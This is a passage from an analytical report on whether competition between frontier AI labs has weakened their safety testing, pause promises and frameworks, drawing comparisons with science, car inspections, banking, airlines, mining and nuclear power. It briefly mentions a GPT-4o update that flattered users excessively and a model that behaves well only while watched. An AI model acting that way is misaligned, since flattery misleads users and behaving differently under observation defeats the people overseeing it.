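That defence does not address the complaint that some tests had disappeared or become weaker. According to City AM, some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. A mistake later that month also showed a limit of automated tests. OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. It later wrote that it had released the update after its standard evaluations looked good, even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior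 was slightly off.

The timing fits the competition explanation better here than it does for the 20 percent pledge. OpenAI allowed six months for testing GPT-4, when it was far ahead, but only days for newer models, when several rivals were close. Still, comparing one lab at two dates can't separate the effect of rivals from the effects of better tools or more frequent releases.

Some safety reports also came late or not at all in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but published its model card, a document that describes a model and its test results, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without an equivalent report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. Expense is unlikely to explain the delays, since writing up finished tests costs a lab very little. The labs may have been rushing, or they may not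 have finished the tests.

### Permission to match a careless rival

In the same April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after it appeared.

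Other companies have similar clauses. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025) that at least six of the 13 organizations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in them, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
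|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: only in an "extreme emergency" | October 2024: broader clause |
| OpenAI | 2023: no clause | April 2025: clause added |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: no clause | February 2025: clause added; September 2025: partly removed |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon | No earlier framework | February 2025: some comparison with other models |

Part of the pattern in these dates has a simpler explanation than a response to growing competition. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, many AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no earlier policy to weaken. The remaining three companies did loosen a policy, and Google DeepMind later removed its main sentence on the subject in a year when competition was increasing.

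Anthropic and OpenAI justify their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help from another. This argument is more convincing for determined attackers, who would use the least protected model, than for accidents. If a chatbot with a million users gives bad mental health advice, and a lab with 500 million users relaxes its safeguards to a similar level, many more people get bad advice.

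A lab also has to judge its rival's model correctly. Williams and colleagues point out that labs struggle to measure what their own models can do and may not know about a competitor's less visible safeguards. A lab that overestimates the rival's abilities or underestimates its safeguards could relax its own safeguards unnecessarily. Small increases in risk can also compound. If each of ten successive releases carries 2 percent more risk than the competing model before it, the tenth is about 22 percent riskier than the starting point, even though no company accepted an increase of more than 2 percent at any step.

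None of the frameworks mentions commercial disadvantage as a reason for such a clause, but Williams and colleagues suggest that it may be one, because safeguards take time and money. They also note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. Such a clause lowers a lab's safety effort only if the lab uses it, and OpenAI's promise to announce any use should at least make that visible.

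### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards a model would need if it reached certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, protects against people with modest expertise who want to make biological weapons. In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a new model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

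A footnote weakened the promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that the extra risk from Anthropic's own models would be small. If it did so, Anthropic would have to admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and promises to delay only in limited circumstances.

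| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic lacks safeguards the policy calls for | Restrict release and further training | No general promise to pause |
| Anthropic clearly leads with a "highly capable" model | As above | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or loses its lead |
| All rivals with such models have strong safeguards | As above | Delay until it matches them |
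| One rival has a better safeguard at similar cost | No specific promise | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard, meaning roughly a model that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields such as AI or weapons development. Anthropic must delay only if it also has clear evidence of its lead or strong evidence of its rivals' safeguards.

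Anthropic refers directly to competition in its explanation. It argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

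But Anthropic also writes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it changed its promise because of competition it expected, not because a particular rival had just pulled ahead. A study that compared safety promises only with current competition would miss this.

Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had shifted its focus toward economic growth and competitiveness. Anthropic had met ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but it thought some higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that called the highest security standard "currently not possible". Part of the change therefore reflects safeguards becoming harder to provide as models improve, regardless of what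 rivals do.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, also of GovAI, point out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. The new policy mainly weakens promises about the future. For example, protection against theft by state-level attackers became a recommendation for the industry. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of safeguards and could lower it if rivals did less, whereas it now starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

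Williams and Freund were critical of Anthropic's new policy at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise they already doubted the company would keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause. The new policy requires regular reports on overall risk, which could show outsiders that Anthropic considers the danger too high even when it goes ahead. Anthropic still writes those reports itself, and they require outside review only in some cases.

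Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in important decisions. Leike told The New Yorker that OpenAI's compute pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool". Safety promises can help a lab keep staff long before the lab has to pay to fulfill those promises. A lab may therefore promise too much early on and back out when it has to bear the costs, even if its rivals are no closer than before.

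Later versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* partly offset the weakening of its promise to wait. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in situations the policy did not list, and in version 3.4, from July, it said it would "strongly consider" doing so. It also let an oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, request outside reviews of its risk reports. In November the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, though the policy may not have required this because several rivals were close behind.

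### Safety effort that grew during the race

Some safety work has expanded while competition has increased. In September 2023, only Anthropic had a safety framework of the kind it calls a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Two years later, 13 organizations had one. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first RSP, and that some companies have since built filters for biological weapons like its own. But a framework costs little to write, and California and the European Union now require some developers to have one, so the number of frameworks is weak evidence of what labs will give up for safety.

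More expensive safety measures are stronger evidence of how companies respond to competition. In May 2025, a month after the reports about OpenAI's testing, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to its new Claude Opus 4 model, although it was unsure the model needed them. Its filters at the time may have added more than a fifth to the cost of running a model. That same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. It argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk much.

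OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's training delay came during the fiercest competition so far. They show that a lab can slow down under pressure, but competition may still have made the delays shorter. Suppose a lab used to test its models for 10 days, and its latest model is so dangerous that the lab would test it for 60 days if it had no rivals. If competition cuts this to 20 days, outsiders see testing time double and conclude that competition did no harm, even though it removed 40 days of testing.

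### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has had outside experts grade AI companies' safety practices since 2024. The fourth edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. The institute's grades for five American companies, including Google DeepMind, show no steady decline.

| | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
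|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |

Most grades rose in 2025, a year of growing competition. But in the latest edition, four of the eight companies that were also in the previous one got a lower grade, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. Three of the eight are Chinese.

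Small score differences between editions mean little, because the indicators and the review panel change. OpenAI scored 2.28 in 2026 and needed 2.3 to keep its C+. The institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, to the section on current harms. The overall score is the average of six sections, so if the new indicators lowered OpenAI's result in that section from a C+ to a C, they would have cut its overall score by about 0.05, more than enough to change the grade. The panel also gained a member, and reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators. The first edition is even harder to compare with the others, because it used 42 indicators and the second used 33.

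The index also rewards disclosure more than spending. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information, can't verify companies' claims, and can't assess how much they invest in protecting models from theft. A lab could raise its grade by publishing tests it had already run, or lower it by declining to answer the survey, as xAI did for the first time since the first edition.

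The institute takes positions on the companies' policies. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". Seven outside experts assigned the grades, but the institute chose the experts, the indicators and the evidence they saw.

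The written findings are more useful here than the grades. The Future of Life Institute concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet those four companies have the four highest grades. Companies further behind may have lower grades because they take more risks to catch up, as weak teams do in some race models, or because they have less money for safety or publish less about it.

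### How much of the decline comes from rivals

Some apparent cuts reflect changed beliefs about what is dangerous. In 2025 OpenAI updated its main safety framework and moved the risk of large-scale persuasion by AI out of it and into the company's rules on model behavior and political use. In 2024 Anthropic raised the maximum interval between its full risk assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Both explanations are plausible, but each change also saved the company work. A lab under pressure will probably accept such arguments more easily, so competition may have an effect even when a change of mind is sincere.

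Revenue growth makes budget shares hard to compare over time. The roughly 100 employees whom Anthropic is moving to alignment and other projects cost $150 million a year, according to the earlier estimate. That is almost 40 percent of Anthropic's 2024 revenue but about 0.2 percent of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Labs may also be partly responsible for the competition, even when they are right to blame their rivals. Tegmark told Axios that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place", because they had stalled regulation instead of pushing to turn their voluntary promises into law.

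The evidence that competition weakens safety efforts is strongest for promises to wait, since Anthropic named its competitors as a reason for dropping one and OpenAI made its safeguards depend partly on what rivals do. The evidence is moderate for testing time and weak for the 20 percent pledge. No public figures show that any lab's total safety spending has fallen, and the growth in staff and safeguards suggests it has usually risen.

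### Separating competition from other causes

Experiments could isolate the effect of the number of rivals in a simplified setting. Researchers could randomly assign players to races between two or five firms, with the same prize, and let each player divide ten tokens between speed and safety each round. If players in the larger races put three tokens into safety and the others put in five, the number of rivals would have caused the difference. AI agents could play thousands of rounds cheaply, but they might imitate papers about AI races from their training data. Human players would face lower stakes than real executives because they would not risk losing a company.

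Role-playing exercises are more realistic but less controlled. In *Intelligence Rising*, players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that races between players were destabilizing. The games were not controlled trials, so they can't show how much having fewer rivals would have changed players' safety work.

The best evidence about real labs would come from surprise releases. Suppose a lab plans 30 days of safety tests for a coding model and 20 for a translation model, and a competitor unexpectedly launches a much better coding model while the tests are under way. If the lab ends up testing its coding model for 18 days and its translation model for 19, the difference between the 12-day cut and the one-day cut suggests that the rival's release shortened testing of the coding model by about 11 days. The translation model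 is a useful comparison because better tools or a new view of risk would probably have affected testing of both models.

A researcher would need many such cases, with plans that the lab recorded before each release. The researcher would also need to check whether safety spending or competition changed first, because careful labs can make a race closer. If a leading lab takes two extra months for safety work, its rivals have time to catch up. A simple comparison would then show high safety spending alongside intense competition, even if pressure from rivals later made the lab cut its tests.

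## What other industries show about competition and safety

Frontier AI has only a handful of leading firms and a few years of commercial history, too little to separate the effect of competition from that of other changes. In other industries, economists can compare thousands of firms or millions of transactions. Competition lowered quality in some of those industries and did no visible harm in others, and researchers still disagree about its effect on banks.

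### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether these scientists hurry more when more credit is at stake. They used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each structure fits the experimental data, so their measure of quality does not depend on anyone's opinion of the paper.

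Hill and Stein predicted future citations for about 16,000 protein structures from facts a scientist would know before starting, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60 percent more likely than those at the 10th to have rival teams working on them at the same time. Teams also finished them more than two months sooner, on projects that typically took about 1.8 years, but the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile.

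The main alternative explanation for the quality gap is that important proteins might be harder to work on. Controlling for a protein's size, which predicts difficulty, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. The gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared different projects by the same lead scientist, so it does not come from careless scientists choosing popular topics.

Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to cover as many proteins as possible and publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals. Quality fell less steeply with a protein's importance for these groups than for everyone else, which suggests that difficulty does not explain the whole decline. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists expected on a project. Those who expected more said they would work faster and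 run fewer quality checks.

Scientists hurried even though few were in an actual race. Rival teams were working on about 10 percent of the most promising structures and 6 percent of the least promising, so most of the damage probably came from fear of a rival who might not exist. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish, though they got less attention than the winners. Firms can therefore cut corners even in an industry that is not winner-take-all.

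Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, usually by running whole new experiments at about $120,000 each. Hill and Stein estimate that the rush has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion in total since 1971, enough to pay for roughly 19,000 to 55,000 repeat experiments.

### Car inspectors competing for customers

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of a test, at the time about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore cannot compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. The driver keeps the car on the road without paying for repairs, while other people breathe the exhaust.

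Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to come back the next year, and a garage that lost them also lost their repair business. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, from an average of 93 percent. Out of 100,000 cars, about 7,000 would normally fail, and with one more competitor nearby, about 70 of those would pass.

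Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates, since nobody had observed it. They checked whether the increase appeared where garages had something to gain. Garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as those of a police department, did not become more lenient when there were more other garages nearby. Garages in general also did not become more lenient with luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. New garages, which had few regular customers, were the most lenient.

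The effect in New York is small, but researchers have since found a much larger one in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) studied more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, including cars in 13 markets where the government added firms. When a competitor entered, the share of cars passing the smog check at existing stations rose from 90 percent to about 95 percent, roughly halving the share that failed. Pass rates started to rise at least six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because existing stations wanted a reputation for easy passes before drivers had a choice.

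The jump was largest where a monopoly got its first competitor, and further competitors added little. This could explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of competition. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which also has several competing firms, they found almost no effect there either.

Barahona and colleagues also estimate that local air pollution rose by about 20 percent after a competitor entered. This estimate is less certain than the one for pass rates, because the government added firms mainly where the number of cars was growing, and the extra cars could have caused some of the pollution. Traffic accidents did not increase, even though stations also passed more cars on the safety inspection. The researchers suggest that drivers notice bad brakes and fix them or drive more carefully, but have little reason to fix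 a dirty exhaust.

If AI followed the same pattern, most of the harm from competition would have come when OpenAI lost its clear lead, and going from five labs to six would change little. But in the race models, extra rivals usually keep increasing the danger.

### Banks with less to lose

A bank that faces little competition earns protected profits for as long as it keeps its charter, or licence to operate. If it fails, its owners lose those future profits, which economists call the charter value. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tested whether competition had reduced this value in the United States and so led banks to take more risk. The logic is the same as in Klein and Leffler's model, where a firm protects its reputation only if it has future profit to lose.

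Suppose a bank's charter is worth $100 million and the bank can make a loan with an even chance of earning $60 million or ruining the bank. The owners expect to gain $30 million and lose $50 million, so they turn the loan down. If competition cuts the charter's value to $40 million, the expected loss falls to $20 million, and they make the loan. Depositors do not object, because the government insures their money. At the time, banks also paid the same rate for this insurance regardless of risk.

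The working-paper version, *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988), covers 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley measured charter value by comparing a bank's market value with the value in its accounts. As competition increased, charter values fell, and banks with lower charter values held riskier assets and less capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). The main doubt is whether low charter values led banks to take more risk, since investors will also pay less for a bank that has already made bad loans.

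Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, repeated the test on data from 1986 to 2003. Charter values rose substantially over this period, but their link with caution weakened. Furlong and Kwan think stricter supervision and higher capital were probably responsible. A regulator that makes every bank hold a large cushion against losses has less need to rely on the owners' fear of losing a valuable business.

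Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, reviewed the evidence, called it "mixed", and argued that competition could make banks safer. In their model, borrowers choose how much risk to take, and competition between banks lowers borrowers' interest rates. Suppose a business borrows $100 and can choose a safe project that returns $115 or a risky one that returns $124 half the time and nothing otherwise. If the project returns nothing, the business goes bankrupt and repays nothing. At 5 percent interest, the business earns $10 from the safe project and an average of $9.50 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one. At 10 percent, it earns $5 from the safe project and an average of $7 from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one and the bank is more likely to lose its money.

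*Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2007) found support for this in data on about 2,500 US banks and 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialized countries. But the US data cover only one year, so they cannot show whether competition made banks safer or banks crowded into places where lending was already safe. A later paper, *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, combines the two arguments in a model. In the model, banks under competitive pressure make safer loans but still fail more often, because thinner profit margins leave them less able to absorb losses.

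AI has no obvious equivalent of Boyd and de Nicoló's borrower. Cheaper models might let a business pay for a second model to check the first one's work, but it could just as easily spend the savings on running more agents unsupervised. Keeley's argument applies more directly, because people outside an AI lab would bear much of the loss if the lab failed, as a bank's insurer does when a bank fails.

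### More money or a bigger prize

Competition usually lowers profits, so it could affect safety by leaving firms short of money. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990) followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, it had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year. For a typical airline in the 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The relationship was at least as strong when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, so better managers at some airlines are probably not the whole explanation.

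The effect came mainly from the smaller airlines in the sample, and Rose found no clear effect for the largest. The estimates are also imprecise because the average airline had little more than one accident a year. The margin of error on the main estimate just includes zero.

Accident risk did not rise after the US government stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes in 1978. Lower profits could still have affected safety, because by Rose's estimates accident rates were falling by about 7 percent a year for other reasons, such as better aircraft. If competition had cut every airline's profit margin by 7.6 percentage points, it would have cancelled about one year of that progress, an effect that is easy to miss in overall accident rates.

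A later study by Peter Madsen found a more complicated pattern. It covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to BYU, where Madsen worked. An accident was 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent that an airline's profit was above or below its goal. The most dangerous airline would then be one close to its goal, where a small saving on maintenance could determine whether it met the goal.

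Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, studied worker injuries across many US industries from 2002 to 2009. When a firm's debt was one standard deviation higher relative to its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6 percent higher. More debt could reflect another problem, such as bad management, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events that changed some firms' cash flow but not others': a tax holiday in 2004, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduced injuries by 8 to 12 percent.

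None of these events was a true experiment, but they affected largely different firms, so a hidden factor is unlikely to have produced the same pattern in all three. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) provides similar evidence. When a firm broke the terms of its loans and its lenders gained more control, pressure to cut costs made its workplaces less safe.

Labs could face similar financial pressure, since their compute commitments resemble debt. If revenue fell short, managers would find it easier to cut a testing budget than to get out of a signed contract for chips.

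But when firms have more money, they often also gain more from working fast, and most of these studies do not separate the two. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) does so for US metal mines. Injuries and safety violations increased substantially when world metal prices rose, but injuries fell when a change gave mines more cash without making production more valuable.

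A mine that makes $1 million a day in profit loses that amount if it closes for a day to repair a tunnel. If the metal price rises and the mine's profit doubles, closing costs $2 million. If the price stays the same but the owner receives $100 million from elsewhere, closing still costs $1 million, and the mine can more easily afford new equipment. In the mines that Charles and colleagues studied, the higher cost of stopping outweighed the benefit of having more money.

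This is probably the most useful result here for frontier AI, because it supports the earlier conclusion that richer labs will test more but wait less. However, the metal price changes were short-lived, which gives a mine a reason to produce while prices are high and repair later. A lasting increase would not, because every month would be equally valuable. AI revenue is not expected to fall back, but a new model's short lead also encourages labs to sell first and fix later.

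### Nuclear plants after deregulation

For decades, most American nuclear plants belonged to utilities whose prices the government set. After states began opening their electricity markets to competition in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that earned the market price for their power. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety to save money. Bier, Joosten and colleagues studied the possible dangers on behalf of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees the plants.

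Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in several safety measures at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same period at those that were not. Safety improved at the sold reactors, and they produced more electricity. In a summary for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, Hausman claims only that safety did not get worse and may have improved.

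Hausman's explanation is that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in sales each day it is shut. A price-regulated utility could often recover some of that money from its customers, but an independent owner could not. Much of the work that keeps a plant running, such as replacing a worn pump before it breaks, also makes it safer.

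Serious problems at reactors are rare, so the estimates are noisy, and utilities did not choose at random which reactors to sell. The improvement might also have come from specialist companies running many plants rather than from the profit motive. Deregulation also did not make reactor owners race each other. An owner who closes a plant for a week of repairs loses a week's sales but does not lose customers for good, and there is no reward for being first.

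### Where frontier AI fits

The table compares the industries on the conditions that seem to matter most. The entries for frontier AI are judgments, and there are too few cases to tell how much weight each condition deserves.

| | Can customers judge quality? | Does a failure stop the firm's income? | Who inspects? | Reward for being first? | Effect of competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Partly | Rarely | Journals, lightly | Yes | Lower quality |
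| Car inspections | They prefer a lax inspector | Only if the state finds out | State auditors | No | More false passes |
| Banks | Insured depositors have little reason to try | Yes, if the bank fails | Government, more strictly over time | No | Disputed |
| Airlines | Mostly after a crash | Partly | Government | No | No visible rise in accidents |
| Nuclear plants | No | Yes, immediately | Government | No | No worse, perhaps better |
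| Frontier AI | For reliability, but rarely for catastrophic risk | Seldom so far | Mostly voluntary | Yes, though not winner-take-all | Weaker promises to wait |

What customers want matters more than whether they can judge quality. Drivers know which garages do lenient inspections and choose them for that reason. An AI customer who is tired of refusals is in much the same position, because other people would bear most of the harm if a lab loosened its filters.

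Unlike the owner of a reactor that is shut down, an AI lab can currently pause and keep earning income. OpenAI kept selling its existing models during its September pause. That would change if regulators took unsafe models off the market. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, a 30-day ban on all its models would cost about $5.5 billion in sales, or 40 times the maximum European fine based on its 2025 revenue. The threat of a ban could give a lab the same reason as a reactor's owner to prevent incidents, but it would also give the lab a reason to hide them.

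Inspection alone does not stop garages from passing cars that should fail. New York audited every garage at least once in 2010, carrying out nearly 7,000 audits in total, but suspended or revoked only 175 licences, about 1.5 percent of the garages in the study. Research that Bennett and colleagues cite on older tailpipe tests suggests that garages fraudulently passed 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should have failed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site full time, and their owners cannot choose a more lenient regulator.

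How labs choose the outside auditors promised in the White House Accord could therefore matter a great deal. If a lab can pick and pay its own auditor, auditors will compete for its business, and one that finds serious problems may lose the contract to another that does not. Companies pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and Bennett and colleagues cite a study in which ratings rose after a third agency entered the market.

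Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each local market for car inspections to a single firm, or assigning drivers to a station and charging them to switch. For AI, a government could assign evaluators to labs and pay them from a common fund. But testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities is much less standardized than testing an exhaust, so a second team might find something that a single evaluator missed. Assigning two evaluators to each lab would keep that benefit without letting the lab choose the more lenient one.

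Frontier AI looks more like structural biology than the other industries in how it rewards being first. Labs cannot fully see each other's progress, and the winner gets a bonus without taking the whole market. The biologists' record suggests that these conditions are enough to make people rush, even without owners or lenders to satisfy, although the biologists' careers did depend on their results. Nobody died because of a low-quality structure. A lab has much more to gain from hurrying and more to lose from a mistake, so the size of the effect in biology is a poor guide to its size in AI.

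### Disasters with no precedent

Most of these studies count common events. Garages test millions of cars a year and American workers suffer millions of injuries, so researchers can detect a change of a few percent. Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to detect such small changes, even in an industry with a long record.

Suppose each of 100 reactors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident every year. The chance that none of them has one over 15 years is about 86 percent, or about 74 percent if deregulation doubled the risk. Fifteen years without an accident would therefore be very weak evidence about whether deregulation had made plants more dangerous. Hausman's results are reassuring about the everyday problems that can lead to a major accident, but much less so about the risk of a major accident.

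The record for AI is even thinner. Five labs operating for four years without a catastrophe would provide 20 lab-years of experience. If each lab-year is an independent trial with the same risk, that record rules out only a yearly risk per lab above about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the risk is not constant, because next year's models will have new capabilities.

Preventing small failures may also do less to prevent large ones in AI than in a reactor. A pump whose failure causes an unplanned shutdown might be the same one the plant needs in an emergency. But stopping an AI agent from deleting customers' files may do nothing about a model that behaves well only while someone is watching. Commercial pressure could therefore make AI products more reliable while the risk of a catastrophe grows.

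Other industries could also learn from their failures. Biologists redid bad experiments, and airlines could study each crash and change their procedures. After a large enough AI catastrophe there might be no second attempt, so a finding that competition did only temporary harm in other industries gives little reason to expect the same in AI.

Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence. In the 1980s, the airlines in Rose's sample reported about 87 hazardous incidents per million departures but had only three accidents. The incident data showed a much clearer link between low profits and danger at small and medium-sized airlines. At the largest airlines, however, higher profits went with more reported incidents. Rose warns that careful companies may report more of what goes wrong. A count of AI incidents would have the same problem, since a lab that monitors its agents closely will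 find more misbehaviour than one that hardly looks. To compare labs fairly, evaluators would need to run the same monitoring at each lab and count the incidents themselves.

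## Whether owners and investors will let a company spend on safety

Shareholders with enough votes can replace a board that spends more on safety than they want, and investors without votes can refuse to put in more money. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up legal structures to limit shareholders' power over the board. But a company that runs short of cash would still need investors' money, and long-term contracts for compute make a shortage more likely.

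### Contracts a lab must pay anyway

A lab's revenue depends on how much customers use its models and can fall within weeks, while its compute contracts may run for years. Consider a hypothetical lab that normally spends 60 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute. It expects a new model to raise revenue from $100 million to $120 million a day, but postpones the release by 30 days. The delay lowers its compute bill if it rents compute as needed, but not if it has already signed contracts for the chips the new model would have needed.

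| $ million a day | No delay | Delay, compute rented as needed | Delay, compute under contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 120 | 100 | 100 |
| Compute | 72 | 60 | 72 |
| Other costs | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Profit | 18 | 10 | −2 |

The lab loses the same sales either way. But over the month, the delay costs it $240 million if it rents as needed and $600 million if it is under contract, and in the second case it makes a loss.

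A lab under contract could at least run safety tests on the spare chips for almost nothing, because it has already paid for them. Long contracts therefore make waiting more expensive but make safety research in the meantime cheaper.

Anthropic's spending commitments are among the largest any company has disclosed. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note on an investor blog, reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. About $213.8 billion of the $895 billion total carries termination rights or conditions, so roughly $680 billion looks firm.

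Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale, according to Mowshowitz. A six-week delay costing $1.5 billion, the top of the earlier central estimate, would use about 1 percent of that. A long halt in growth would be much harder to afford. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate, it would fall about $37 billion a year short of Anthropic's average commitments to 2030, even before the company paid its staff. The $131 billion would cover that gap for three and a half years at most, and the $81 billion from the share sale would add about two more. Anthropic can easily pay for short delays, but it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that it won't need a long one.

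### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation permits its directors to spend on safety but does little to compel them to. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that Anthropic's charter does not specify how directors should weigh shareholders' interests against the public's. Under Delaware law, the directors owe duties only to the company and its shareholders, so someone harmed by a model could not sue them for neglecting the public benefit.

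The choice of directors therefore matters more than their legal duty. Anthropic divides control between several classes of shares, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The table also draws on two accounts of the filing, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

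| Holder | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes most directors | No say in strategy or daily management |
| Seven co-founders (Class F) | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the other board seats | Ends once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |
| Employees (Class E) | Votes on a few specified matters | No general vote |
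| Public shareholders (Class A) | At most 49.9% of general votes | Cannot outvote the founders |
| Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google (Class N) | A share in the profits | No vote unless the law requires one |

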